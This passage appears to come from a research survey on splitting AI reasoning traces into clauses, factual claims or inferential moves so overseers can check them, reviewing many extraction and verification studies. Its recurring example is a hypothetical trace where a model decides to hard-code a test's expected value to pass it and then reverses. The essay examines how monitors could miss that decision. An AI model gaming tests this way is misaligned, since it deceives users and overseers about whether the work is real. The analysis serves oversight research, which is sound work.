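Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Threading the Needle*, ran both an EDU segmenter and a connective detector on model reasoning. They were studying questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as how someone will feel after retaking a test they had failed. A trace often considers several answers before settling on one, and the researchers wanted to extract what it offers for and against each. Their pipeline has five steps:

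1. A reasoning model, either DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ, receives the question with its possible answers and writes a trace.
2. The same model lists the sentences in the trace that support or oppose each answer.
3. A companion model without special reasoning training puts the list into a fixed format.
4. The segmenter and the detector divide the original trace, and the researchers pool the resulting units.
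5. A program replaces each extracted statement with the unit whose characters match it most closely.

The last two steps are needed because the models often left out important content, added padding, or reworded and even invented statements. Using the units restores the trace's own wording in the extracted statements.

The segmenter was trained on GUM and the detector on the PDTB. On test data from the same collections, the segmenter had an F1 score of 82.3 and the detector 94.7. F1 combines precision, the share of the tool's marks that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct marks that the tool finds. The segmenter's recall was 80.7%, so it missed nearly one boundary in five. Chen, Liu and colleagues didn't test either tool on traces, and they warn that reasoning is often informal and fragmented.

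To check the pipeline, an annotator marked the supporting and opposing passages in 30 traces by hand, ten from each of three question sets. Replacing the extracted statements with discourse units raised the similarity to the annotator's passages, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.68 to 0.81 in one set, 0.79 to 0.88 in another and 0.82 to 0.87 in the third. Part of this gain comes from how similarity was measured. The annotator marked text in the trace, and three of the four measures behind the score compare wording, grammar or spelling, so any step that restores the original words should raise the score.

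In the main experiment, three small language models read the statements and ranked the possible answers, and the researchers compared these rankings with people's. On nearly every measure, the models' rankings matched people's better with the discourse units than with no explanation or with explanations that a model wrote specifically for each answer. For the questions about social situations, with DeepSeek-R1's traces and one of the three small models, the rank correlation with people was 0.55 without explanations, 0.56 with the extracted statements, and 0.65 with supporting units only.

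The last figure reflects two changes, because the researchers had also dropped the opposing statements. Opposing statements alone made the rankings worse, perhaps because traces tend to reject answers in vague terms. With supporting statements alone, the version with discourse units still did best in most settings. But none of these comparisons used whole sentences as the replacement, so the results are better evidence for returning to the trace's own words than for using clauses as the unit.

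Matching by characters also fails when a clause depends on context. Suppose a model extracts the statement "The model decides to hard-code 17 to pass the test" from the example trace. The unit with the closest spelling is "but hard-coding 17 would pass the test", which is only a prediction. The actual decision, "so I'll do that", shares few characters with the statement. The program would therefore replace an accurate description of the plan to cheat with a harmless remark about the test.

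### Whether schemes for prose fit traces

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing discourse schemes are not fully compatible with traces, for two reasons. First, traces contain a lot of verification and similar behaviour, which is rare in well-organised news and argument. Second, each part of a trace can depend only on earlier parts, as in improvised speech, whereas organised prose often has parts that depend on later ones.

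The history of RST supports the first reason. Its developers studied edited or carefully prepared text, and the RST site presents it as a way to describe texts, not the process of writing them. The standard RST relation closest to the reversal in the example is probably Antithesis, which joins an idea the author favours to one the author disfavours. The author of an essay usually disfavours the second idea from the start, but in the trace the model adopts the plan to cheat and drops it a moment later. Labelling this Antithesis would hide the change of plan, which matters for monitoring.

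The second reason matters when an explanation follows what it explains. Suppose the model had written "I'll hard-code 17, because that would pass the test." RST allows a satellite on either side of its nucleus, so an analyst would record the second clause as the reason for the first. But the model wrote the decision first, so the words of the second clause can't have influenced it, although an earlier calculation behind those words might have. Anyone who used discourse relations to guess which units influenced which would need to account for this.

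Lee and colleagues also find trees too restrictive. The sentence "Let me fix the loop instead" takes up an option from the third sentence, replaces the plan to cheat and acts on the user's request. A tree that joins neighbouring parts can't show these three links separately, so Lee and colleagues use a graph whose links run from earlier units to later ones.

These objections concern the relations and the shape of the structure. None shows that a clause is the wrong size, so the best reply is to keep the clause and change how clauses connect. RST allows this because analysts may add to its set of relations. Lee and colleagues do something similar themselves. They start from sentences, divide a sentence when its clauses do different jobs, and connect the units with relations made for traces, including verification and backtracking.

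Research on conversation suggests that such a scheme can work on unedited text. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory also takes the clause as its elementary unit, but it uses a graph and has relations for acknowledgements, corrections and clarification questions. In *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs*, Tomisaki, Mikami and colleagues (2026) tested a parser that links each unit in turn to earlier ones. On conversations between people building things in Minecraft, its average F1 was 0.79 in both English and Japanese, and it scored 0.72 on corrections in English. On chat from a board game, its average was about 0.60 and its English score for corrections was 0.38, based on only 23 examples.

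Traces would be harder to parse in some ways. Those collections treat each chat message as a unit, so they don't test whether a program can find the clauses inside a long sentence. The parser also considers only links of up to 15 units, because longer ones are rare in such conversations. In a long trace, a model could easily return to a much earlier approach.

Another advantage of clauses is that they can combine into larger units. RST uses the same relations at every scale, so several clauses could together form one correction, even one that runs over several sentences like the correction in the geometry trace.

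However, new relations don't help with finding the boundaries, such as deciding whether "x = 20 − 3 = 17" is one clause or two, or what to do with "The sum is—". A segmenter trained on other kinds of text would probably also need training on annotated traces, as Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest.

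## Claims

Clauses keep the trace's own wording, so some, like "so I'll do that", are unclear on their own. Extraction avoids this by rewriting the trace as a list of claims. Fact-checkers developed the method for ordinary answers from language models, such as biographies, and researchers have begun to apply it to traces.

A claim is a proposition that the trace puts forward as true. A proposition is the content of a statement, as distinct from its wording, and can be true or false. In the example trace, "the sum is short by 2" could become "the function returns 2 too little" without changing the proposition. The first sentence of the trace contains two propositions. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) extracts claims from traces about logic puzzles and records them as pairs (c, i), where c is the claim and i is the number of the sentence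 that asserts it. A claim that the model makes in three sentences gives three pairs with the same c.

"Puts forward as true" rules out suppositions and plans. "Suppose the sum is short by 2" contains the same proposition as "the sum is short by 2", but it doesn't commit the model to it. If the sum turns out not to be short, only the second is a mistake. "Let me fix the loop" is a plan, and a model that never fixes the loop has dropped the plan rather than gotten a fact wrong.

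### How extraction works

The best-known early method is FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model, guided by eight worked examples, breaks a text into small facts, and the score is the share of those facts that a reference source supports. Later methods do more before they split anything. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, trained a model to take each sentence through four steps:

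1. Select. Decide whether the sentence contains anything that evidence could confirm or refute, and keep only that part.
2. Resolve. Rewrite that part so that it stands alone, using the question and the neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns and vague references. If that is impossible, drop the sentence.
3. Find relations. Note any cause, time order, negation, attribution or similar relation that the meaning depends on.
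4. Split and restate. Write out the smallest factual units that preserve those relations.

The example's second sentence is "Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2." Both halves can be checked, so the first step keeps the whole sentence. The second step specifies which loop and which sum. The third marks "since" as causal, and the fourth produces one claim about the loop and one about the sum. Preserving the causal link requires either a longer second claim or a third claim.

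The second step is harder than it looks because sentences can be ambiguous. Claimify, the extractor in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), looks for unclear references and for grammar that allows two readings. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the interpretation, and otherwise discards the sentence. It puts inferred words in brackets so that readers can see what it added.

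Some claims also need a time. For example, "The function returns 15" stops being true once the model fixes the loop. Berdoz and colleagues face the same problem with claims like "There is already a 4 in column 5", whose truth depends on how much of the grid the model has filled in.

### The example trace as a list of claims

| Sentence | Claims | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| The test expects 17 but my function returns 15. | The test expects the function to return 17. Before any repair, the function returns 15. | The contrast |
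| Since the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2. | The function's loop skips the last two entries in the list. The function's sum is 2 too low. | The causal link |
| I could fix the loop, but hard-coding 17 would pass the test, so I'll do that. | Hard-coding 17 would make the function pass the test. | The option of fixing the loop; the decision to hard-code 17 |
| Wait, the user asked for a general solution. | The user asked for a general solution. | The interruption |
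| Let me fix the loop instead. | None | The new plan |

The first step removes the decision to cheat, before any splitting. Metropolitansky and Larson instruct their extractor to cut a mixed sentence down to its checkable part, and "so I'll do that" is not checkable. The list would contain the same six claims even if the third sentence had ended with "but I won't do that".

### How small is atomic?

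Researchers often ask for "atomic" claims, which contain a single fact. Metropolitansky and Larson object that splitting has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" can be split into one claim per state, but an extractor could go on to produce "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT extracted different numbers of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT extracted more in 48 of those.

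How finely a trace is split into claims can change its score, the percentage of claims that are true. If one of four claims is false, the score is 75%. Extracting four more trivial truths, such as "the function has a loop", raises it to 87.5% without any change to the trace. FActScore produces many trivial claims. From a sentence about Harrison Ford's birth, it extracted "1942 is a year" and "July is a month". Across six test settings, it averaged 22.92 claims per input, compared with 8.14 for the method of Magomere and colleagues.

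Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tested directly whether smaller claims are easier to check. They define

atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

so a claim with one fact is at level 0, one with two facts is at level 1, and one with sixteen is at level 4. They started from single facts that people had marked in biographies by ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, and merged them in pairs to reach each higher level. They also split the single facts into partly empty statements, such as "String exists" for a book called *The String*, and called this level −1.

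Small language models then judged each claim true or false. Their confidence was measured as |P(True) − P(False)|, so a checker that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a confidence of 0.8. Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy (0.88). Among checkers given retrieved passages as evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was most confident at level 0, an older Llama at level 1, and a fine-tuned T5 at level 2. Today's best models are far larger and may be most confident at other levels, but the result counts against any fixed rule that smaller claims are better.

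Lu and colleagues next trained a program to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding it when the checker became more confident. For PerplexityAI claims with two or four facts, this raised accuracy by an average of 0.12 over existing methods. For ChatGPT claims with four facts, it was less accurate than all four alternatives, scoring 0.652 with retrieved passages while they scored between 0.809 and 0.887. The researchers attribute the weaker ChatGPT results to harder claims and a checker not good enough for them.

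The labels for merged claims may also have contributed. A merged claim counts as true only if every fact in it is true. If 90% of single facts are true, independently of each other, then 0.9⁴, or 66%, of four-fact claims are true, and only 0.9¹⁶, or 19%, of sixteen-fact claims. A checker that tends to answer "false" therefore scores better on claims that merge more facts. When the checker worked from sample verdicts instead of evidence, all four alternatives scored exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims, as they would if the checker rejected everything and 83.5% of the claims were false. Some of the trained program's apparent loss may come from accepting more claims.

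### Errors that splitting introduces

No one seems to have a general guarantee that splitting preserves truth. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion for this in the work it covered.

Measured error rates are often low. Metropolitansky and Larson found that 99.0% of Claimify's claims followed from their source, compared with 89.1% for the weakest of the four methods they tested. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked 410 claims by hand and found one that misrepresented its source and 13 that made sense only in context. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers about animal health, found problems in 11 of 120 split passages, but correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006.

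A claim can follow from its source and still mislead a fact-checker because it leaves out context. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles yields the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which a fact-checker might reject after finding Smith's views on healthcare. They took claims that followed from their source and compared the verdict on each with the verdict on a version that restored the missing context. With Google Search supplying the evidence, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, though some of these differences may come from the searches returning different pages.

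Splitting can also create a false claim from ambiguous grammar. In one of Magomere and colleagues' examples, the footballer Mauro Icardi plays for Galatasaray, "on loan from Ligue 1 club Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team". The extractor produced the claim that Icardi is on loan from the national team, and the checker accepted it, although national teams don't lend players.

Several comparisons found that checking was less accurate when claims were split. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) reports that one 7-billion-parameter checker averaged 73.30 on whole claims and 65.67 on split ones. The drop was largest, from 67.04 to 53.11, for claims that require connecting four pieces of evidence. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting numerical claims into sub-questions lowered accuracy because some sub-questions led the model onto side issues. Earlier, *MiniCheck*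 (2024) found no consistent benefit from splitting, at two to four times the cost.

Low error rates in extraction and large losses in checking can occur together because small errors add up. These systems usually accept a sentence only if they accept every claim drawn from it. Suppose a checker accepts each true claim 95% of the time, independently. A true sentence that yields two claims then passes 90% of the time, and one that yields eleven passes only 57% of the time. In one of Magomere and colleagues' test sets, their method drew about two claims per sentence and FActScore drew about eleven.

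The same arithmetic explains why splitting helps find falsehoods. When a long answer is mostly right, a checker that judges it whole can easily miss the wrong part. Magomere and colleagues tested this on long chatbot answers. Lu and colleagues' program, which extracted fewer than two claims per answer, recognised 93.69% of supported answers but caught only 8.02% of unsupported ones. Magomere and colleagues' method extracted about 31 claims per answer and caught 50.00% of unsupported answers, but recognised only 61.06% of supported ones. An overseer who worries more about missed errors than false alarms would reasonably choose Magomere and colleagues' method.

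*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) adds that splitting a claim helps when each part has its own evidence and the verdicts on the parts are reliable. Some traces meet both conditions. Berdoz and colleagues can test claims against a program that runs the puzzle, and anyone can check "the function returns 15" by running the function.

### Conditions, suppositions and retractions

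Most of these error rates come from factual prose, which consists largely of plain assertions, but traces also contain many statements made only under a condition or later withdrawn.

Extraction, like cutting by clause, can break up a conditional. An extractor could split "If the list is empty, the sum is 0" into "the list is empty" and "the sum is 0", though the model asserted neither. It should keep the whole conditional as one claim. Magomere and colleagues' guidelines require human annotators to keep conditions when splitting text into claims. But the checklist they use to reward their extractor during training gives necessary qualifiers a weight of only 0.15, so "The sum is 0" could lose its condition and still score 0.85 if the judge found no other fault.

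The instructions in *The Warrant Gap* (2026) require every qualifier in the original to appear in at least one of the resulting facts. The two careless claims could satisfy that rule, because one of them mentions the empty list. The paper also tests checking each fact a second time with the full original in view, which would at least let the checker see the word "if".

Assumptions made for contradiction cause more trouble, because their scope can run over many sentences. A model debugging the example function might write:

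> Suppose the loop reads every entry. Then the sum is 17. But the function returns 15, so the loop skips something.

If the entries do add up to 17, this is good reasoning. An extractor that ignored "suppose" would extract two false claims from it, that the loop reads every entry and that the function's sum is 17. A fact-checker would then report two errors, though the model made none.

Here the word "suppose" is close by, but in a long proof it may be dozens of sentences back. Magomere and colleagues' extractor takes only the two preceding sentences as context, and Claimify takes five. If the supposition is further back, the extractor's input may not show that a statement depends on it. A wider window would help but take more compute.

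Labels can also help distinguish suppositions from facts, if the scheme has a label for suppositions. *VeryTrace* (2026) converts a trace into steps labeled "assume", "deduce", "compute" or "conclude". Its "assume" label is for establishing a fact from the context, so no label fits a supposition made in order to be refuted. Berdoz and colleagues mark some claims as tentative and don't look for the reasoning behind them. This avoids treating a supposition as a fact, but may lose steps that the model took under it.

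A retracted statement is different, because the model did put it forward as true. If a trace contains "The sum is short by 3. No, it's short by 2", both claims belong on the list, with a note that the model withdrew the first. An extractor that works sentence by sentence can record the withdrawal only if its input extends far enough past the sentence to include it. Claimify resolves and splits each sentence without any of the text that follows. A second pass over the finished list could mark withdrawn claims, so that someone reviewing the final answer could ignore them while someone studying the model's arithmetic could still count them.

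### Should the claim be the unit?

The argument for claims has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Oversight asks whether the things in a trace are true.
2. Truth belongs to propositions, not to stretches of text.
3. So the proposition is the right unit for oversight.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated premise that the unit should be whatever has the property in question. That premise is reasonable, but it supports judging propositions more than rewriting them. A grader can read "the sum is short by 2" in context, work out which proposition it expresses, and judge that proposition.

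The first premise is weaker than the second because overseers also look for intentions, such as the decision to hard-code 17, and for doubts. A doubt like "I'm not sure the loop is the problem" is useful to a reviewer even if the loop is the problem, because it shows that the model may have been guessing.

Defenders of claims can reply that intentions and doubts fit the format if the extractor records them as claims about the writer, such as "The model decides to hard-code 17 so that the test passes". This would restore the missing decision to the list, and a monitor that reads claims in place of the trace needs something like it. But it has costs:

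- The trace is usually the only evidence. A checker can confirm that the model wrote down a decision, but not that the decision guided what it did.
- A verdict of "true" stops being reassuring. The monitor has to ask whether the decision is acceptable, which is no longer a question about truth.
- The claim needs a time. The model has the plan after the third sentence and has dropped it by the fifth.
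- Small changes in wording matter. "The model will hard-code 17" is a prediction, and it turns out false because the model changes its mind. A fact-checker would then record a factual error in place of an abandoned plan to cheat.
- The list grows. The example would gain at least three claims, for the option, the decision to cheat and the new plan.

Rewriting also makes attribution harder, because a restated claim has no span in the trace to delete and no position to resample from. Berdoz and colleagues link each claim to its source sentence, but this doesn't isolate the claim. Deleting the example's first sentence would remove two claims at once. A claim that the model repeats elsewhere would survive the deletion, which is a reason to treat repeated content as one unit when resampling.

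An extractor can copy claims instead of rewriting them. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) instructs its extractor to reproduce claims exactly, even implausible ones, so that it doesn't correct mistakes before they can be checked. But the same instructions ask for standalone sentences, and a sentence like "so I'll do that" doesn't stand alone when copied exactly. A researcher could store both versions, intervening on the original span and judging the restated claim. The influence score would then cover the whole span, which may contain several claims, but the verdict would apply to only one of them.

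## Inferential moves

The list of claims for the example trace leaves out an inferential move, the link that "since" makes between the skipped entries and the shortfall. To describe an inferential move fully, an annotator has to give its premises, its conclusion, and what justifies the step between them. In "the loop skips two entries, so the sum is short by 2", the text gives the premise and the conclusion, but "so" only indicates that there is a justification.

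### The licence for a step

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, writing in 1958, called this licence a warrant. A warrant is a general statement that entitles someone to draw conclusions of one kind from evidence of another kind, and people often leave it unstated. It is one of six roles in Toulmin's model of argument. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, used the model to build a system in which people and language models work on the same argument, with each role stored separately. The example's second sentence would fill the roles like this:

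| Role | Purpose | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The conclusion at stake | The sum is short by 2 |
| Grounds | Evidence for the claim | The loop skips the last two entries |
| Warrant | The rule that makes the evidence relevant | Leaving entries out of a sum lowers it by their total |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | How addition works |
| Qualifier | A limit on the claim's strength or scope | None, though "probably" would be one |
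| Rebuttal | When the claim may not hold | The skipped entries don't add up to 2 |

The sentence contains only the claim and the grounds. Even with the warrant, the argument would still lack the total of the skipped entries.

The Argument Interchange Format, a common format for argument software, stores reasoning steps separately from the claims they connect. Its information nodes hold propositions, and its scheme nodes hold applications of a pattern of reasoning, such as an inference or a conflict. *The Argument Interchange Format* defines the two kinds of node as disjoint sets, so no node can be both a claim and an inference. In this format, the example's second sentence becomes a claim about the loop, a claim about the sum, and an inference between them. A grader can then mark both claims true and the inference faulty.

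An inference node can also be labeled with its argumentation scheme, a recurring pattern of reasoning with critical questions for testing arguments of that kind. The decision to cheat fits the scheme for practical reasoning: the model's goal is for the test to pass, hard-coding 17 would make it pass, so the model will hard-code 17. Critical questions for this scheme include whether the action would defeat another goal and whether there is a better way to reach this one. Both answers appear later in the trace: the user wants a general solution, and fixing the loop would provide it.

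A move is harder to locate in the text. Inference Anchoring Theory, which connects arguments to the dialogues they occur in, ties a claim to the utterance that asserts it and an inference to the transition between utterances. Traces are similar. If a researcher deleted "since" from the example, most readers would still take the skipped entries as the reason for the shortfall. A move therefore has no span of its own to delete, so intervening on it requires changing a premise or the conclusion.

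### True claims and a bad step

The main argument for treating moves as units is that every claim in a passage can be true even when the step between them is bad. Suppose the function in the example receives the list 4, 6, 7, 0, 0, which adds up to 17. The loop skips the last two entries, and the function returns 15. Both claims in "the loop skips two entries, so the sum is short by 2" are true. But the skipped entries are zeros, and the sum is short because the function starts its running total at −2 instead of 0. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately will find no mistake, and someone who trusts the sentence and repairs the loop will still get 15.

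Someone who defends claims as the unit could add the link to the list as another claim, but a simple conditional would not expose the bad step. Under the simplest logical reading of "if", a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Both parts of "if the loop skips the last two entries, the sum is short by 2" are true here, so the conditional is true even though the skipped entries are zeros. A more general claim, "whenever a loop skips the last two entries of a list, the sum is short by 2", would expose the step because it is false for a list ending in 4 and 6, whose sum would be short by 10. A causal claim, "the skipped entries caused the shortfall", would also expose it because it is false for the list with zeros. However, someone would have to find the move before writing either claim.

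A bad step between true claims can still do harm when someone is deciding which repair to make, or when a developer rewards the step in training, because the same reasoning will give wrong answers on other lists. A reader who only wants the value of the sum can reasonably ignore it.

### Linked premises and undercuts

*An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that turns short texts into argument graphs. It distinguishes linked premises, which support a conclusion only together, from convergent premises, each of which is a reason by itself. "The loop skips the last two entries" and "those entries add up to 2" are linked, because neither establishes the shortfall alone. The example's first sentence is a convergent premise, because if the test's expected value of 17 is correct and the function returns 15, the sum is short by 2 whatever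 the loop does.

Whether premises are linked or convergent affects both how many units there are and how each is judged. Linked premises belong to a single move, so one false premise makes the whole move fail. Convergent premises form separate moves to the same conclusion, so when one fails the others can still hold. In the example of the list that ends in zeros, the argument from the loop fails, but the subtraction still shows that the sum is short by 2.

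Telling linked premises from convergent ones takes judgement. Pirozelli and colleagues tested their program on 42 textbook arguments averaging 332 characters, which are far shorter and tidier than real traces. Two annotators rated the program's treatment of linked and convergent premises at 2.85 out of 3 on average, but they gave the same rating only 80% of the time, the lowest agreement on any of the five qualities they rated.

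Objections can also target an inference instead of a claim. Pirozelli and colleagues illustrate this with "The lawn is wet. Therefore, it rained." The reply that the lawn is dry is a rebuttal because it rejects the premise, while the reply that the sprinkler ran overnight is an undercut because it accepts the premise but denies that it shows rain. "The last two entries are both 0" undercuts the example's second sentence because it is compatible with both claims but means that one no longer supports the other.

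The reversal in the example trace is arguably an undercut too. "The user asked for a general solution" is an objection to treating a passed test as a good enough reason to hard-code 17, not to the claim that hard-coding it would pass the test. An analyst could instead treat it as a direct reason against hard-coding, and so as a rebuttal of the decision. Either way, the objection is to an inference or a decision, and the list of factual claims includes neither, so it shows only two true statements that don't conflict.

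Pirozelli and colleagues represent an undercut by inserting an empty node in the middle of the inference for the attack to point at. The annotators also rated this part of the program highly, but only eight of the arguments contained an undercut.

### Premises that nobody wrote

Most everyday arguments leave some premises unstated. Pirozelli and colleagues' program uses a language model to suggest the missing premises for each inference. One of their texts is an argument that a teacher will have to pass every student, because failed students would leave and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The program added the premise that teachers have to follow the board's priorities, which the argument depends on and a critic could easily dispute. The researchers warn that the procedure can also add trivial statements.

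A harder difficulty is that different premises can complete the same move. Any of these would get from "the loop skips two entries" to "the sum is short by 2":

- The skipped entries add up to 2.
- Every entry in the list is 1.
- Each skipped entry lowers a sum by 1, whatever its value.

The last premise confuses the number of entries with their total. A model that relied on it would be right about this list only by luck. The trace doesn't show which premise the model used, if any.

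People who reconstruct arguments often follow a principle of charity and supply the premise that makes the argument strongest. This is sensible in a debate, but an overseer who does it will repair the steps that should be flagged. It would be safer to record the added premise as the annotator's own and mark the move as incomplete. Someone would still have to decide how serious the gap is, because nearly every move in ordinary prose is incomplete in this sense.

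### How large is one move?

If annotators are to write out what a step relies on, they also need to know when to stop. Lewis Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), turned this problem into a comic dialogue. The Tortoise accepts two premises adapted from Euclid:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

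The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides are equal. The Tortoise refuses to accept Z without a further premise, C, which says "if A and B are true, Z must be true". Achilles adds C, and the Tortoise accepts it but points out that getting from A, B and C to Z takes another conditional, D, and then another, E. Months later, Achilles has written a thousand and one steps and has millions to go.

Nobody published a response to Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* in his lifetime, according to Abeles and Moktefi (2017), but philosophers of logic now regard it as a classic. The usual lesson is that a rule of inference can't be just another premise. At some point a reasoner has to apply a rule instead of stating it. This supports giving inferences their own type of node. It also means that an extractor told to write out everything a step relies on would never finish, so it needs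 a step size that it accepts without expanding further.

Carroll's extra premises are useless to anyone who can already see that Z follows, but it is also easy to divide a step in useful ways. The step from the skipped entries to the shortfall could be split into three moves: the loop skips the entries, so it doesn't add them; it doesn't add them, so the result is too low by their total; their total is 2, so the sum is short by 2. The whole trace could also count as a single move from a failing test to a decision to fix the loop.

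Research on mathematics teaching offers some evidence about the step sizes that people find natural. In a 2005 experiment, 37 students proved theorems with a mock computer tutor that four experienced human tutors operated in turn. The tutors rated every step for size as well as correctness, and they sometimes rejected correct steps as too detailed or too large. Schiller, Benzmüller and Van de Veire, in *Judging Granularity for Automated Mathematics Teaching* (2006), report that this happened to only about 2 of the 25 utterances in an average session.

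They then tried to predict the ratings by counting how many steps each inference would take in formal logic. In one standard system, the steps that tutors considered appropriate took 5.00 formal steps on average, and those they considered too large took 10.33. But the standard deviations were 5.14 and 7.72, so the count couldn't reliably separate the groups. Formal steps are also much smaller than the steps in ordinary reasoning. For example, a textbook would take one step to conclude that a belongs to V if a belongs to U and U is a subset of V, but the formal system takes six, as Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller (2008) show in *Proof step analysis for proof tutoring*.

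Counting applications of definitions and theorems matched the tutors' sense of step size more closely. *Proof Granularity as an Empirical Problem?* (Schiller and Benzmüller, 2009) gives an example in which a mathematician rated three correct next steps in the same proof. Applying a definition once was "too small", applying it twice was "appropriate", and going on to apply another definition and finish that part of the proof was "too big".

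A step's size also seems to depend on the reader. In the 2008 study, a program learned to predict tutors' ratings of 47 steps. One rule it found was that a step is too large if it applies definitions or theorems more than three times, and another was that it is too large if it uses more than one concept new to the student. The two rules were about equally accurate, and 47 steps are too few to show which is better. How hard a step is for a machine to check is a poor guide to its size. Schiller, Dietrich and Benzmüller describe a teaching system that gave an automated prover five seconds to check each step. The prover accepted some large leaps and failed on some steps that looked easy.

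Unlike a tutor, who wants to know whether a student understands, an overseer wants to know whether a step is sound. A sensible rule for an overseer is to stop dividing a step once the person or program checking it can judge it reliably. A weak checker might then need smaller moves than a strong one for the same trace.

### Building moves from traces

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, add links from each step of a solution to its premises. They call the result a PARC, after the title. Let sᵢ be a step and Pᵢ a set of earlier steps, and let F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) be 1 if those earlier steps are enough to verify sᵢ and 0 if they aren't. Pᵢ is the set of premises if

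F(sᵢ | Pᵢ) = 1, and F(sᵢ | Pᵢ without sⱼ) = 0 for every sⱼ in Pᵢ.

In other words, the premises are sufficient and none of them is spare.

If each clause of the example is a step, the premises of "the sum is short by 2" are that the test expects 17 and that the function returns 15. The subtraction requires both and nothing else. The skipped entries aren't in the set, although they are the reason stated in the trace. The definition therefore identifies what a checker needs, which can differ from the stated reason. It also excludes unstated premises, because only earlier steps qualify. Where premises are convergent, more than one set can satisfy the definition.

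Mukherjee and colleagues asked language models to find each step's premises in two ways. In the first, the model saw everything up to a step and listed all of that step's premises at once. In the second, it judged every pair of steps separately, which takes n(n − 1)/2 questions for n steps, or 10,296 for a trace of 144 sentences. Asking about pairs was also less precise. On correct solutions to school problems, it raised GPT-4o's recall from 93.66% to 99.01% but lowered its precision from 89.38% to 75.32%. With pairs, models often counted a premise of a premise as a direct premise.

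When asked for all premises at once, the larger models had high recall. Llama 3.1 70B found 96.82% of the premises in solutions to competition problems, though only 69.80% of the steps it named were premises. Mukherjee and colleagues argue that missing a premise is worse than including an extra one, because a checker can't verify a step without everything it depends on. The reference answers came from another model, o1-preview. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and disagreed with its premises in four.

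The links also make it possible to distinguish native errors, which are mistakes in the step itself, from accumulation errors, which are sound steps from a false premise. If a model miscalculates the shortfall as 3 and then correctly adds 3 to 15, the addition is an accumulation error.

Mukherjee and colleagues compared a checker given the whole solution so far with one given only a step's premises. Using only the premises raised average accuracy in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and problem set. On incorrect solutions to school problems, Llama 3.1 70B detected 12% of accumulation errors with the full solution and 57.54% with only the premises it had identified. Using only the premises also produced more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, the model's accuracy fell from 96.24% to 77.91%.

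The smaller context may not explain all of the gain. The full-solution checker had to choose among all the error types at once. The other method asked separate questions about arithmetic and logic, then used a program to follow the links and find accumulation errors, so some of the gain on those errors probably comes from the program. The solutions were also ordinary step-by-step answers from a small model, without the detours of a long trace.

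LogicTrack deals with unstated premises directly. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, have a model write each step as a context, an explanation and a conclusion. The context contains the given premises and earlier conclusions that the step uses. The explanation states what the step would otherwise take for granted, such as "a father is a parent". Checking then works as follows:

1. A language model translates the three parts into formal logic.
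2. A logic solver tests whether the context and explanation could be true while the conclusion is false. If they couldn't, the conclusion follows.
3. The system also checks that the step's assumptions are consistent, that they come from the given premises, and that any added common sense is acceptable.
4. The two checks yield a combined score. If the score is too low, the model rewrites the step.

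A step gets partial credit if the solver can neither prove nor refute it. This would happen if the explanation for the example's shortfall omitted the total of the skipped entries. If the explanation instead said that each skipped entry lowers a sum by 1, the solver would pass the step because the conclusion follows from that false rule. Only the check on added common sense could catch the error. The solver determines whether the formal version of a step is valid, but a person or another system still has to judge the unstated premise and the translation.

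Having more steps pass the solver doesn't always improve accuracy. On one set of logic problems, LogicTrack cut the share of unverified steps in Gemini 2.5's reasoning from 75.63% to 27.79%, but accuracy fell from 79.31% to 77.59%. On another set, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 54.27% to 79.90%. Because the model writes its steps in the required format, the method also changes the reasoning it checks. An overseer with a finished trace would first have to extract the three parts.

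In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) work from finished traces. They split a trace into sentences, link them with PARC's method, look up facts on the web and send inferences to a solver. Before linking, they set aside sentences with nothing to verify, such as "Let us consider this approach" and "This seems reasonable". In the example, they would probably also set aside "Let me fix the loop instead", and with it the final decision.

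### Plans, checks and reversals

Excluding plans such as "so I'll do that" makes sense if an inference has to lead to something true or false. But such a decision has a stated reason, and a reader can ask whether the reason is good enough, so it is an inferential move in the broad sense that includes practical reasoning. A solver can't check it without some statement of the model's goals.

Checking and backtracking are harder to count as inferences. "Let me check the sum" states no conclusion. "Let me fix the loop instead" has a reason, but it also cancels an earlier plan, whereas a deduction only adds to what the model has already established. A scheme that covers such steps needs labels for text that asserts nothing and links for relations such as checking a result or replacing a plan.

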